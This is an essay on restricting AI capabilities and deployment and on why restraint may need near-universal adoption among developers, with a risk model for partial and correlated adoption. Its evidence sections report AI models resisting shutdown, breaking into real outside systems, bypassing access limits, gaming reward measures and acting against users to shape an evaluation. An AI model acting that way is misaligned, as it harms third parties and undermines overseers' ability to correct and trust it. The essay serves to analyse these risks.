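# Restricting AI capabilities for safety and the need for near-universal adoption

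## What it means to restrict an AI system

Restricting an AI system means making it less capable than its developer could make it, or using it in fewer settings than its abilities would allow. A company might train a model for a single narrow task, stop training below some level of ability, keep the finished system off the internet, or sell access only to customers it has vetted. The first two measures are *capability restrictions*, which deliberately limit what a system can do. Keeping the system offline and vetting customers are *deployment restrictions*, which limit where a system is used, who uses it and what access it has, whatever its abilities.

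Some restrictions are meant to stop people from misusing AI. Others are needed because developers cannot reliably give an AI system the objectives they intend. If they could, there would be much less reason to restrict it.

### How a system ends up with the wrong objective

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They run a large network of adjustable numbers on data, score its output, and adjust the numbers to improve the score. The resulting system scores well, but it may not be pursuing what the developers intended.

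Sometimes the problem is the measure used to train the system. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes a simulated boat race in which the developers rewarded the system for hitting green blocks along the course. The system learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. In another case, people rated a robot hand on how well it grasped objects, and the system learned to place the hand so that it looked to them as if it was grasping the object. Such problems are usually easy to fix in a small game. They get harder to fix as systems find strategies that their designers would never have thought of, and finding such strategies is a large part of what makes advanced AI useful.

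An AI system can learn the wrong objective even when the measure used to train it is sound. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same score throughout training, so the training could not distinguish between the two objectives. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an objective nobody intended, which shows up only in unfamiliar conditions. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether knowing how an agent was trained is enough to predict what it will do somewhere new. It starts from the premise that researchers know rather little about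 how successive stages of training combine, and covers agents from more than 100 different training pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

Fine-tuning a language model, which means giving a finished model extra training, can produce bad behaviour on prompts unrelated to the training task. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured this across 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways. They also warn that the usual rates depend heavily on which questions testers ask and how they grade the answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on the effect. Its experiments reproduced it, but an apparently instant cure turned out to depend largely on the length of the responses in the training data. It is still unclear how robust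 the effect is. Either way, narrow training does not restrict a general model to a narrow task, because most of its general abilities remain.

"Objective" is shorthand here. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an overview by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, argues that it is fair to speak of a self-driving car's goal as long as doing so helps predict what the car will do. This discussion does not depend on whether AI systems have objectives in any further sense.

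### Why a wrong objective might lead to power-seeking

Carlsmith reserves the word *misaligned* for unintended behaviour that comes from a system's objectives rather than from a lack of skill. A trading system that loses money because it wrongly forecast a share price is not misaligned in this sense. Most misaligned behaviour doesn't threaten the whole world, even when it does real harm. For example, a system running an electricity grid might, in certain storms, supply town A and leave town B without power. That could be a disaster for town B, but engineers can switch the system off and repair it.

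The more worrying case is a grid system that takes over outside computers to improve its service to town A, or blocks the engineers who come to switch it off. This is *misaligned power-seeking*, in which an AI system gains or keeps influence in ways its designers did not intend.

Carlsmith's reason for expecting it begins with two abilities, planning and strategic awareness. Planning means using a model of the world to choose actions that lead to outcomes the system's criteria rate highly. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent what would follow if, for example, the system had more computing power or people tried to turn it off. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, can plan but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. Suppose a system has both abilities and an objective that is slightly wrong. Money and computing power help with almost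 any objective, and so does continued operation, since a system that is switched off can't achieve anything. The system's search for good plans will therefore tend to find plans that include getting and keeping these things, even if no one ever rewarded it for having them. This claim is called *instrumental convergence*.

An experiment by the AI company OpenAI shows a toy version of this. OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room and rewarded them only for staying hidden or finding the hiders, yet the agents learned to seize the room's movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place. The result is only suggestive because, as Carlsmith points out, the trainers were not trying to prevent this behavior.

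Developers of real systems would try to prevent attempts to gain power by penalising any they can see, and a system might come out of training with a settled habit of ignoring such plans. Carlsmith thinks this is a real possibility and would be very good news. But the habit might not hold, because the system's model of the world would still include the fact that power is useful, and its planning would have to ignore that fact every time.

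Another objection is that people plan and understand their situation perfectly well, yet mostly do not try to take over anything. Carlsmith answers that for most people the attempt would not be worth the effort. Few will devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, though nearly anyone would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. I think this reply is important for what follows because, on this view, power-seeking depends on abilities and opportunities as well as objectives.

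The evidence from existing systems is mixed. 80,000 Hours cites tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged attempts to shut it down, sometimes even when explicitly told to allow them. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents that were more serious, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company blamed recklessness and biased reasoning about whether the targets were real. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. The incidents were misaligned behaviour with real victims, but they fell some way short of a bid for power. In a separate set of Anthropic case studies, models came closer to one by acting against a user's instructions to protect another model or to shape an evaluation.

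### Objectives, capabilities and circumstances

Carlsmith splits the developer's job in two. The developer has to make sure that the system's objectives do not lead to misaligned power-seeking in any situation within some set *X*. Then the developer and everyone else who makes decisions about the system have to keep it inside *X*. If *X* covered every situation the system could meet, nobody would need to confine it. The smaller *X* is, the more safety depends on confining the system.

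A developer can try to make an AI system safer by changing its objectives, its capabilities or its circumstances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists nearly the same three factors as conditions for people to lose control of an AI system. The system would need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and an environment that gave it the opportunity. Loss of control requires all three, so a developer who cannot fix the propensity can still work on the capabilities and the environment.

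But limiting an AI system's capabilities or circumstances does not fix the system itself. The coin-collecting agent still heads for the old spot, and the developer has only arranged for it to do little harm when it gets there.

One way to restrict an AI system is to limit its capabilities. Carlsmith imagines a system that is highly skilled at one kind of scientific research but has no skill at hacking or persuasion. It might be about as useful for curing cancer as a more general system. If training has left it with the objective of producing results that reviewers rate highly, which is close to but not the same as producing true results, it may well fake data. But it cannot break into the reviewers' computers or talk a technician into giving it more access, so the harm is limited to bad science, which other scientists have some chance of catching.

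One way to build in such a gap is to control what the model learns from. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered a model's training data to remove documents on a stand-in for dangerous biological knowledge. The filter first checked documents against a list of prohibited terms, and only those containing at least one went on to closer review. The aim was a model that durably lacks that knowledge but keeps its general knowledge. However, a narrow system isn't necessarily safe. One that is good only at biology could still design a virus, so it matters a great deal which skills the developer leaves in.

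A system's circumstances can limit the harm it does. If a factory robot's objective is units per hour, when its owner wanted *working* units per hour, it may ruin a day's production. But with no connection to the outside world, it cannot order materials, move money or copy its software to another machine. The robot rates low on all three factors that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses to describe a system's surroundings: how critical the things it touches are, what channels it has for affecting the world, and what it has permission to do.

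Carlsmith compares restricting an AI system to hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants as much money as he can get. The client pays Bob for the work and keeps him away from the company bank account, and the law makes theft not worth the risk. These measures don't make Bob more honest, and if he is a better hacker than his client thinks, he may already have access to the account. Limits on an AI system's circumstances likewise hold only while the system lacks the ability to get around them, or while nobody makes a mistake in setting them up.

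Anthropic's four incidents came from a mistake of that sort. The tests were meant to run offline, and the models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but that a model should behave well even when isolation fails. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) listed milder cases, some in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has now cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This is a deployment restriction, which limits what the model can reach without changing the model itself.

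### What is built, what is released, and who may use it

A developer can restrict an AI system in several ways, including limiting who can use it and which requests it answers, but people often use the word "restricted" without distinguishing them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. In June it launched one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone, but separate AI systems screened its traffic. When they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a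 small group of approved users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the newer models, with organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research able to apply for the less restricted version.

These are all deployment restrictions. A capability restriction would have meant training a model without those skills, or not training it at all. Screening the public's requests helps considerably against criminals but does very little to prevent harm that begins inside the company. The September assessment concerned models in the developer's own tests, which ran without the safeguards in its released products. A limit on who may use a model also lasts only as long as the developer keeps possession of it. Anyone who stole a copy would get everything the model can do, but if the model had no hacking skills, the thief would have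 to supply them.

### Whose restraint counts

A *frontier developer* is a company, state or group able to build systems at or near the highest existing level of capability. California's SB 53, an act on the most advanced AI models, instead covers developers that have "trained or initiated the training" of a model using very large amounts of computing power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A regulator can check whether a developer has done this, but the test leaves out a government that has the chips and staff to train such a model and has not yet begun.

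Whether a restriction protects anyone depends on whether the developers able to build a dangerous system adopt it. A *holdout* is a developer that has this ability and does not adopt the restriction. *Near-universal adoption* means adoption by all, or all but a negligible few, of the developers that have it. Many firms make AI that sorts mail or recommends films, and their adoption would not reduce the danger. If four developers in the world could build a dangerous system and three of them adopted the restriction, there would be one holdout, even if thousands of other firms had also adopted it.

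This group also differs from the frontier developers. The frontier moves, while the level of ability at which a system becomes dangerous may stay roughly the same. The leading developers are the only members of the group when they first pass that level, but developers well behind the frontier may reach it later and join them. It is uncertain where the level lies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts do not agree on which combination of capabilities would let a system escape human control.

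A developer in this group can make its own systems less likely to cause a catastrophe by training them without the most dangerous skills, keeping them away from critical infrastructure, and checking that these restrictions are actually in place. But other developers may be less cautious, as Carlsmith observes, and the public is exposed to every developer's systems. How much one developer's restraint protects the public therefore depends on what the others do.

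## The argument that restraint must be shared by nearly everyone

Many people who worry about advanced AI think that restricting it works only if nearly every developer able to build a dangerous system does so. Their argument goes like this:

1. Restricting an AI system makes it less useful.
2. Several developers can build a dangerous unrestricted system, or soon will be able to, and their number is growing.
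3. These developers differ in what they believe about the danger, what they value and what they stand to gain.
4. So at least one of them will not restrict its systems.
5. One unrestricted deployment can cause a catastrophe.
6. The other developers' restraint does not prevent that catastrophe.

Most of these pieces appear in Carlsmith's 2021 report, though not in this order. Premises 5 and 6 support the claim that nearly everyone has to adopt the restriction, while the first four explain why developers won't all do so by choice. One can accept one half without the other. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) questions the common view that coordinating not to build more dangerous AI is incredibly hard. Several people supposedly trapped in an arms race themselves say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk, so Grace asks what exactly makes coordination difficult.

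Every premise except the fourth is empirical. Anyone can check the first three, at least roughly, by looking at what customers pay for, who has the chips and staff, and what the heads of AI companies say in public. The last two are harder to check because they concern a catastrophe that has not happened. The fourth is an inference, and it isn't conclusive, because ten developers might differ a great deal and all still be careful enough, or a law might hold them to one standard whatever they believe.

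### What a restriction costs

One general system can be more convenient than several narrow ones, even when each narrow one is better at its task. Carlsmith gives the example of a phone, which people carry even though its torch, camera and speakers are all worse than the best separate ones. A company would rather not buy new robots each time it redesigns its factory, and someone who wants help with email, scheduling, travel and research would rather have one assistant than coordinate four. If the four assistants coordinate well enough among themselves, they may together amount to a general agent, and then keeping each one narrow has achieved little.

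Training methods can also lead developers to build more general systems. OpenAI trained GPT-3, an early language model, on text until it was fairly general, then tuned it for particular tasks such as coding. For a job like running a company, there may be too little data to train a narrow system directly.

Carlsmith illustrates how tempting useful capabilities could become by imagining that scientists engineer chimpanzees much cleverer than people. The scientists keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and devise winning political strategies, but they would seize power if they got a good enough chance. When the next pandemic arrived, the pressure to use them would be intense, and politicians who refused their help would lose elections to those who accepted it.

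People still disagree about how much usefulness is lost by restricting AI. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) discusses Aguirre's proposal to build "tool AI" instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Carlsmith agrees that safer kinds of system could in principle provide many of the same benefits, but guesses that the trade-offs will be more severe than Aguirre hopes.

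### Limits that the frontier overtakes

Suppose a developer stops at a level of ability where it can keep its system safe. Carlsmith's general concern is that there will probably be strong incentives to make frontier systems more capable, and a safety strategy that cannot keep up with them while remaining competitive risks becoming obsolete. The restricted system would be as safe as before, but people would now need to worry about the more capable systems instead.

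A capability limit becomes obsolete when other developers pass it, but a limit on a system's circumstances could fail even if there were only one developer in the world, because that developer's own system could become too capable for the limit to hold. Carlsmith divides limits on circumstances into limits on options, such as cutting off internet access, and limits on incentives, such as making sure that the system would lose more by lying than it would gain. Both depend on security, monitoring and enforcement, which have to improve as frontier systems do.

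Restricted systems may still be useful before they fall behind. A developer could make some fairly advanced systems safe, perhaps quite narrow ones, and use them to search for safety methods that work at higher levels of capability and to help guard more capable systems. But Carlsmith warns that this plan might not work. If the first systems don't find adequate methods, the developer may build more capable ones to continue the search, and those may fail too. This could go on until the developer reaches or passes the limit of what it can keep safe.

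### More developers, more chances of failure

Carlsmith expects that once some developers can build systems capable of seeking power, more and more developers will be able to, unless someone prevents it. Some will overestimate how safe their systems are or dismiss the damage those systems could do. Others will tolerate more risk, care more about profit than about harm to the public, or work where no regulator or court would hold them to account.

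Carlsmith suggests an analogy with the winner's curse in auctions. When many bidders estimate the value of the same oil field, the winner tends to have overestimated it. Similarly, if many developers estimate how dangerous a system is, the one that deploys it will tend to have underestimated the danger. This can happen even if the average developer gets the danger about right, and it gets worse as the number of developers grows.

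Each additional developer is another chance that someone will be careless, but this matters mainly if safety takes real caution. If giving AI systems the intended objectives turned out to be easy, even careless developers would manage it.

A catastrophe might also result from the combined misbehaviour of many uncoordinated systems, even if each deployment adds only a little risk or does only limited harm. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously. It would undercut the argument for near-universal adoption, because each developer that held back would remove part of the danger.

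Carlsmith is also cautious about relying on abstract reasoning about competitors. Drug companies compete and gain from being first to market, but they have not raced to the bottom on safety, perhaps because market forces, regulation and legal liability have kept minimum standards high enough. Similar dynamics plausibly apply in many industries, and which safety problems result is an empirical question, including in AI. This mainly challenges the inference that some developers will not restrict their systems. A drug company's managers may privately think that trials are a waste of time, but they run them because they can't sell the drug otherwise.

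However, a drug regulator's authority stops at the border. In the 2026 essay, Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about domestic law restraining a country's companies, though less so than about restraint between countries. Even if domestic law worked, its effect would be limited while other countries were less restrained. No international body has the authority over governments that a government has over its companies. Some competitors may also not believe that the risk is real. They would rush ahead whatever the others did, and would not want an agreement for everyone to slow down.

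### If anyone builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares make a much stronger claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its central sentence, quoted by the news site Lawfare, they write that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet, builds an artificial superintelligence" with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

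MIRI's *The Problem* describes superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Its minimum picture is a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed, doing about two centuries of thinking every week. MIRI grants that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to find ways to need fewer. It also thinks a safe superintelligence is possible in principle, though not with anything like today's methods.

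*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a critical book review in The Argument, identifies three premises that the book defends at length: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this are doomed. The review finds two more premises that the book assumes with little argument.

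The three explicit premises all strengthen the claim that one unrestricted deployment can cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that deploying a superintelligence *will* cause one, whoever does it and however careful they are. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at over 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to over 10%. The figures are not directly comparable, because Carlsmith's accounts for possible government action, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

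The definition of superintelligence can obscure some of the disagreement. The draft treaty published alongside the book, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, defines it as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. By this definition, a superintelligence could kill everyone, but proponents still have to show that it would and that developers are on course to build one.

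If the strong claim is true, it does not matter which developer of superintelligence is more cautious. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* quotes Yudkowsky as calling OpenAI's management noticeably worse than the rest and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, and adding that the law should treat them all the same. Carlsmith's 2026 essay describes a hypothetical race in which one country's superintelligence would carry a 50% risk of extinction and its rival's a 60% risk. The safer country has some reason to build it first if it expects its rival to continue regardless. If both risks are close to 100%, that reason nearly disappears.

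Yudkowsky had already argued in 2022 that restricted systems would not stop unrestricted ones. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* predicts that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Building only a weak system would not help, because one of the others would build a stronger one. Yudkowsky points out that a sponge is safe, but building one would not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Preventing that would take a system powerful enough to stop every other developer, and Yudkowsky believes that no system could do this and still be weak enough to be safe. The support for this belief is thin, since it rests largely on nobody having named an exception yet.

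Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) goes further and argues that partial restraint does not give partial protection. Preventing a coal plant from being built means less carbon dioxide in the air, but on Yudkowsky's view, stopping 5% of AI research would only slightly delay everyone's death, not save 5% of the people. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut the laboratory down, Google would appoint someone else, and if Google gave up AI research, its researchers would move to other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, rivals would buy that company's chips.

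These examples are persuasive for a single company, but the 5% figure holds only if nothing useful happens in the extra time. If safety research advanced far enough during the delay, it could save everyone. So the value of partial restraint depends on how long a delay it causes and what researchers can do in that time.

### A ban without exceptions

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a rule that covers only most developers would achieve very little, and so would helping the most careful developer win. MIRI argues that oversight in the United States and a few close allies would not be enough, and calls for a worldwide ban. As a first step, it wants governments to create an "off switch" by identifying the relevant developers, tracking the hardware and confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, so that they could shut that work down. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*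 (2025), by MIRI researchers, compares this path with several others, including light regulation much like today's, an American national project, and countries sabotaging one another's AI work. The researchers judge the risk of catastrophe unacceptable on every path except the off switch followed by a halt.

Yudkowsky argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that restrictions must cover the whole world because borders would give no protection. If data centres were legal only in Iceland, he writes, they could still produce the superintelligence that kills everyone else. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, he would normally leave the matter to them and the company. If it harms people nearby, cities and countries can each set their own rules. But he thinks a product that kills people on the other side of the planet is a matter for treaties.

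Under the draft treaty, members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and put any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, under international monitoring. They would also restrict research into better training methods and faster chips. The research restrictions address a problem Yudkowsky had raised in *AGI Ruin*. He argued that restraint by all the powerful developers only postpones the danger unless hardware and software progress stops across the whole Earth. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, likewise propose halting dangerous advances while keeping access to current, safe applications.

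Treaty members would deny AI chips to countries that did not join. If those countries tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use sabotage or military force. Even a few exceptions would be too many, according to the notes to the draft. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and has probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons without signing it, and North Korea did so after signing and leaving. A treaty on superintelligence with the same record would have failed, because the drafters consider a single superintelligence built by a non-signatory comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

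In the book's online supplement, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* nevertheless cites nuclear weapons as a success, because there has been no large-scale nuclear war in over eighty years. It suggests that a delay of that length might well be enough for AI. I think the precedent is weaker than this implies. States with nuclear weapons can choose not to use them, but by Yudkowsky and Soares's account, a state that built a superintelligence would have no such choice.

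Their claim also affects whether anyone would refuse to join. If building superintelligence is suicide, no government that understands this has a reason to try. According to the supplement, people who expect a country to defect are picturing leaders who see a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. So the strong claim makes universal adoption more necessary, but also easier to achieve if leaders believe it. If some don't, the treaty has to rely on threats against them. The supplement predicts that even a leader who doubted the claim would not want to defy a coalition that included the United States, China and Russia.

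Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, also wants the world to be able to restrain AI development, but thinks even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference. In the 2026 essay, Carlsmith supports continued technical work on safety and warns that some international restrictions could concentrate power or unwisely give ground to authoritarian regimes. These drawbacks might outweigh the benefits of a restriction that would only slightly lower the risk of catastrophe. They look much smaller if the alternative is near-certain extinction, and the supplement accepts that enforcing a ban could justify even war.

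## How risk adds up when only some developers adopt restrictions

Carlsmith thinks that even limited restraint could make a significant difference, while Yudkowsky thinks it would only slightly postpone everyone's death. Part of their disagreement is about how the risks from different developers combine. If ten developers can build a dangerous system and five of them restrict theirs, the total risk might fall by half or hardly at all.

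### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Economists study a similar question about public goods, which benefit everyone in a community regardless of who pays for them. They traditionally assumed that the community gets the sum of what its members contribute. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that other rules matter in practice.

Suppose three neighbours put in 2, 5 and 8 units of effort. If they are clearing litter from a beach, the community gets all 15 units. If each is building one stretch of a sea wall, and each unit adds a metre of height, the wall protects them only up to 2 metres, because the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. If they are separately looking for a cure for a disease, and everyone can use the best one found, the community gets 8. Hirshleifer calls the rule for the wall *weakest-link* and the rule for the cure *best-shot*. One more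 unit from the neighbour who gave 8 helps with the litter and the cure but not the wall, while one more from the neighbour who gave 2 raises the wall to 3 metres.

The argument for near-universal adoption treats restraint as a *weakest-link problem*, like a sea wall, where everyone's protection depends on the smallest contribution. A developer that doesn't adopt the restrictions contributes nothing.

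Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, ask whether and how the idea of a public good helps with advanced AI. The answer probably differs from one part of AI safety to another. A reliable way to give AI systems the intended objectives would resemble the cure, because one team could find and publish it. Other dangers build up like litter. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a dangerous system that emerges from a combination of publicly available algorithms and hardware, with no single team responsible. It calls the build-up "AI pollution", and each developer that adds less to it helps a little. The industry's reputation is closer to the wall. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one AI developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, because every company could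 lose the public's trust after an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

Hirshleifer concluded that the shortfall is milder under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, even though a single shirker can ruin a weakest-link good, and that it is worse under the best-shot rule. A neighbour who skimps on the wall gets flooded, so he has more reason to contribute than one who can skip the beach clean-up and still enjoy the others' work. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) by having people contribute in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed the theory.

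For AI, this is encouraging only if every developer believes the danger is real. A developer who doesn't believe it will adopt no restrictions, and then the others gain nothing by making theirs stricter.

### A formula for partial adoption

The weakest-link rule is too strict, because an unrestricted AI system might not cause a catastrophe. Suppose *N* developers can build a dangerous system and *k* of them restrict theirs. Let *p* be the chance that an unrestricted developer causes a catastrophe over some period. Let *r* be the share of that chance that remains after restriction, so *r* = 0 means the restriction works perfectly and *r* = 1 means it does nothing.

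An unrestricted developer gets through the period without causing a catastrophe with probability 1 − *p*, and a restricted one does so with probability 1 − *rp*. If the developers' failures are independent, multiplying these probabilities together gives the chance that all of them get through. The risk *R* is the chance that at least one does not:

R = 1 − (1 − rp)^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

The table works this out for ten developers. The values of *p* and *r* are illustrations, not estimates of the real danger.

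| *p* | *r* | None restrict | Five restrict | Nine restrict | All ten restrict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0 | 9.6% | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0 | 65% | 41% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | 0 | 99.9% | 96.9% | 50% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 99.9% | 97.6% | 68% | 40% |

When *p* is 1%, partial adoption cuts the risk almost in proportion to the number of developers who adopt restrictions. If five of the ten developers adopt them, the risk falls by about half, and if nine do, it falls by about nine-tenths. When *p* is 50%, the risk falls by only three percentage points if five developers adopt restrictions, because the other five would probably cause a catastrophe anyway.

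One developer's restraint prevents a catastrophe only if that developer would have caused one and nobody else does. If the restriction works perfectly, the probability of this is *p*, the chance that an unrestricted developer causes a catastrophe, multiplied by the chance that none of the remaining holdouts causes one. With ten developers and a *p* of 50%, the first to adopt the restriction lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, and the last lowers it by 50 points. If *p* is 1%, the first lowers it by 0.9 points and the last by 1 point, so each adoption reduces the risk by about the same amount.

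A rough test is to multiply the number of holdouts by *p*. If the result is well below 1, the risk is roughly proportional to the number of holdouts. If it is 2 or 3, a catastrophe is likely and removing a few holdouts changes little. Many fairly safe developers can therefore pose as much risk as a few dangerous ones. With a hundred developers at 1% each, the risk is 63%, and if half of them adopt restrictions, it falls only to 39%.

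The length of the period matters for the same reason. Suppose each of ten developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year. If five of them restrict, the risk over one year halves. Over thirty years, the risk is 95% if none restrict, 78% if five do and 26% if nine do. Even so, restraint by five developers roughly doubles the expected wait before a catastrophe.

If *p* is 100%, the formula reduces to the weakest-link rule, and *R* stays at 100% until the last holdout joins. Yudkowsky and Soares hold something close to this view about superintelligence. The developers' risks simply add up when *p* is very small. So people who disagree about partial restraint may agree on the arithmetic but disagree about *p*, which is a separate question of evidence.

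The bottom row of the table shows that universal adoption may not be enough either. If a restriction removes 90% of a 50% danger, each developer still has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the total risk across ten developers is 40%. If the restriction removed 99% of the danger, the total would be about 5%. With dangerous systems, developers may therefore reduce risk more by improving an imperfect restriction than by persuading the last holdout to adopt it. Persuading the last holdout lowers the total risk from 68% to 40%, while improving the restriction lowers it from 40% to about 5%.

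The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same as more developers restrict their systems, but *p* might rise if customers and staff move to the holdouts. Rules that cover only some firms can also reduce safety in other ways. In the economic model of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a weak safety standard that applies only to firms adapting a general AI model for particular uses can make the final products less safe than no standard at all.

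### When developers fail for the same reason

The assumption that developers fail independently is probably wrong. Developers train their systems in similar ways, and nobody knows how hard it is to give a very capable system the intended objectives. If it is hard, it will probably be hard for everyone. Failures would then share a cause, which is called *correlated failure*, and if one developer's system failed, the others' probably would too.

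Suppose there is a 50% chance that the problem is so hard that any unrestricted developer will cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that it is so easy that none will. Each unrestricted developer has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, as in the third row of the table, but the total risk is now 50% whether none, five or nine of the ten developers adopt the restriction. It drops to zero only when the tenth does.

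With no restrictions, the total risk is 99.9% if the ten developers fail independently, because at least one will almost certainly fail. Correlation between their outcomes lowers this risk, because in the easy case they all succeed. But it also means that partial adoption doesn't reduce the risk, because in the hard case one holdout does as much damage as ten.

Even when *p* is low, partial adoption may not reduce the risk. If there is a 1% chance that the problem is hard, and any holdout would then cause a catastrophe, the risk stays at 1% until the last holdout adopts the restrictions. If failures were independent, with the same *p* for each developer, the risk would fall almost in proportion to the number of developers who adopt restrictions.

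Less extreme versions fall in between. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be hard or easy, but an unrestricted developer has a 10% chance of getting through safely in the hard case. The risk is almost exactly 50% whether no developers restrict or five do, and 45% if nine do. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the problem is hard, and that each holdout would then have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk falls from 6.5% to 4.1% when five developers restrict and to 1% when nine do. The effect of partial adoption depends on how dangerous each holdout would be if the problem were hard, rather than on the average over both cases.

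This makes published estimates of the total risk harder to interpret. Carlsmith's later estimate of the chance of catastrophe, rounded down, is 10%. If ten developers produce that risk and fail independently, each contributes about 1%, and restraint by half of them would cut the total to about 5%. If the 10% instead reflects a one-in-ten chance that everyone's systems are dangerous, restraint by half of the developers would leave it at 10%.

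Much of Carlsmith's uncertainty seems to be about factors that affect all developers, such as whether it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power than ones that look attractive but do. Carlsmith names the ease of alignment as one source of correlation between developers, but also expects differences in caution to matter unless alignment turns out to be easy. Restraint by only some developers could therefore still do some good, though probably less than a calculation that treats their risks as independent suggests.

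There is some evidence that different companies' models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking wrong answers at random would have given 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random picks. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated direct link between them.

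Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models on ten sets of test questions. They estimated how differently two models produce text by compressing their answers together, since texts with shared patterns compress better. They then measured how much more often than chance the two models made the same errors. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 the maximum, this excess was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Building systems that work differently might therefore reduce shared failures, but having different companies build them doesn't guarantee this.

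*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about how correlated models are can change drastically with the definition of independence and with the models and questions included. More importantly, these studies measure wrong answers on tests. Two models might make the same mistakes in chemistry and still differ in whether they would resist shutdown. The studies are a good reason not to assume that models fail independently, but they don't show how correlated catastrophic failures would be.

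Restrictions can also share a weakness. In the bottom row of the table, all ten developers restrict their systems and a 40% risk remains. If they all used the same method, and it failed either for everyone or for no one, the risk would be only 5%. But if the method did fail, all ten systems would fail at once, and no working restricted system would be left to help.

### When one developer carries most of the risk

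Real developers differ in how capable their systems are and how carefully they run them. The calculation can account for this by multiplying together each developer's own chance of operating safely.

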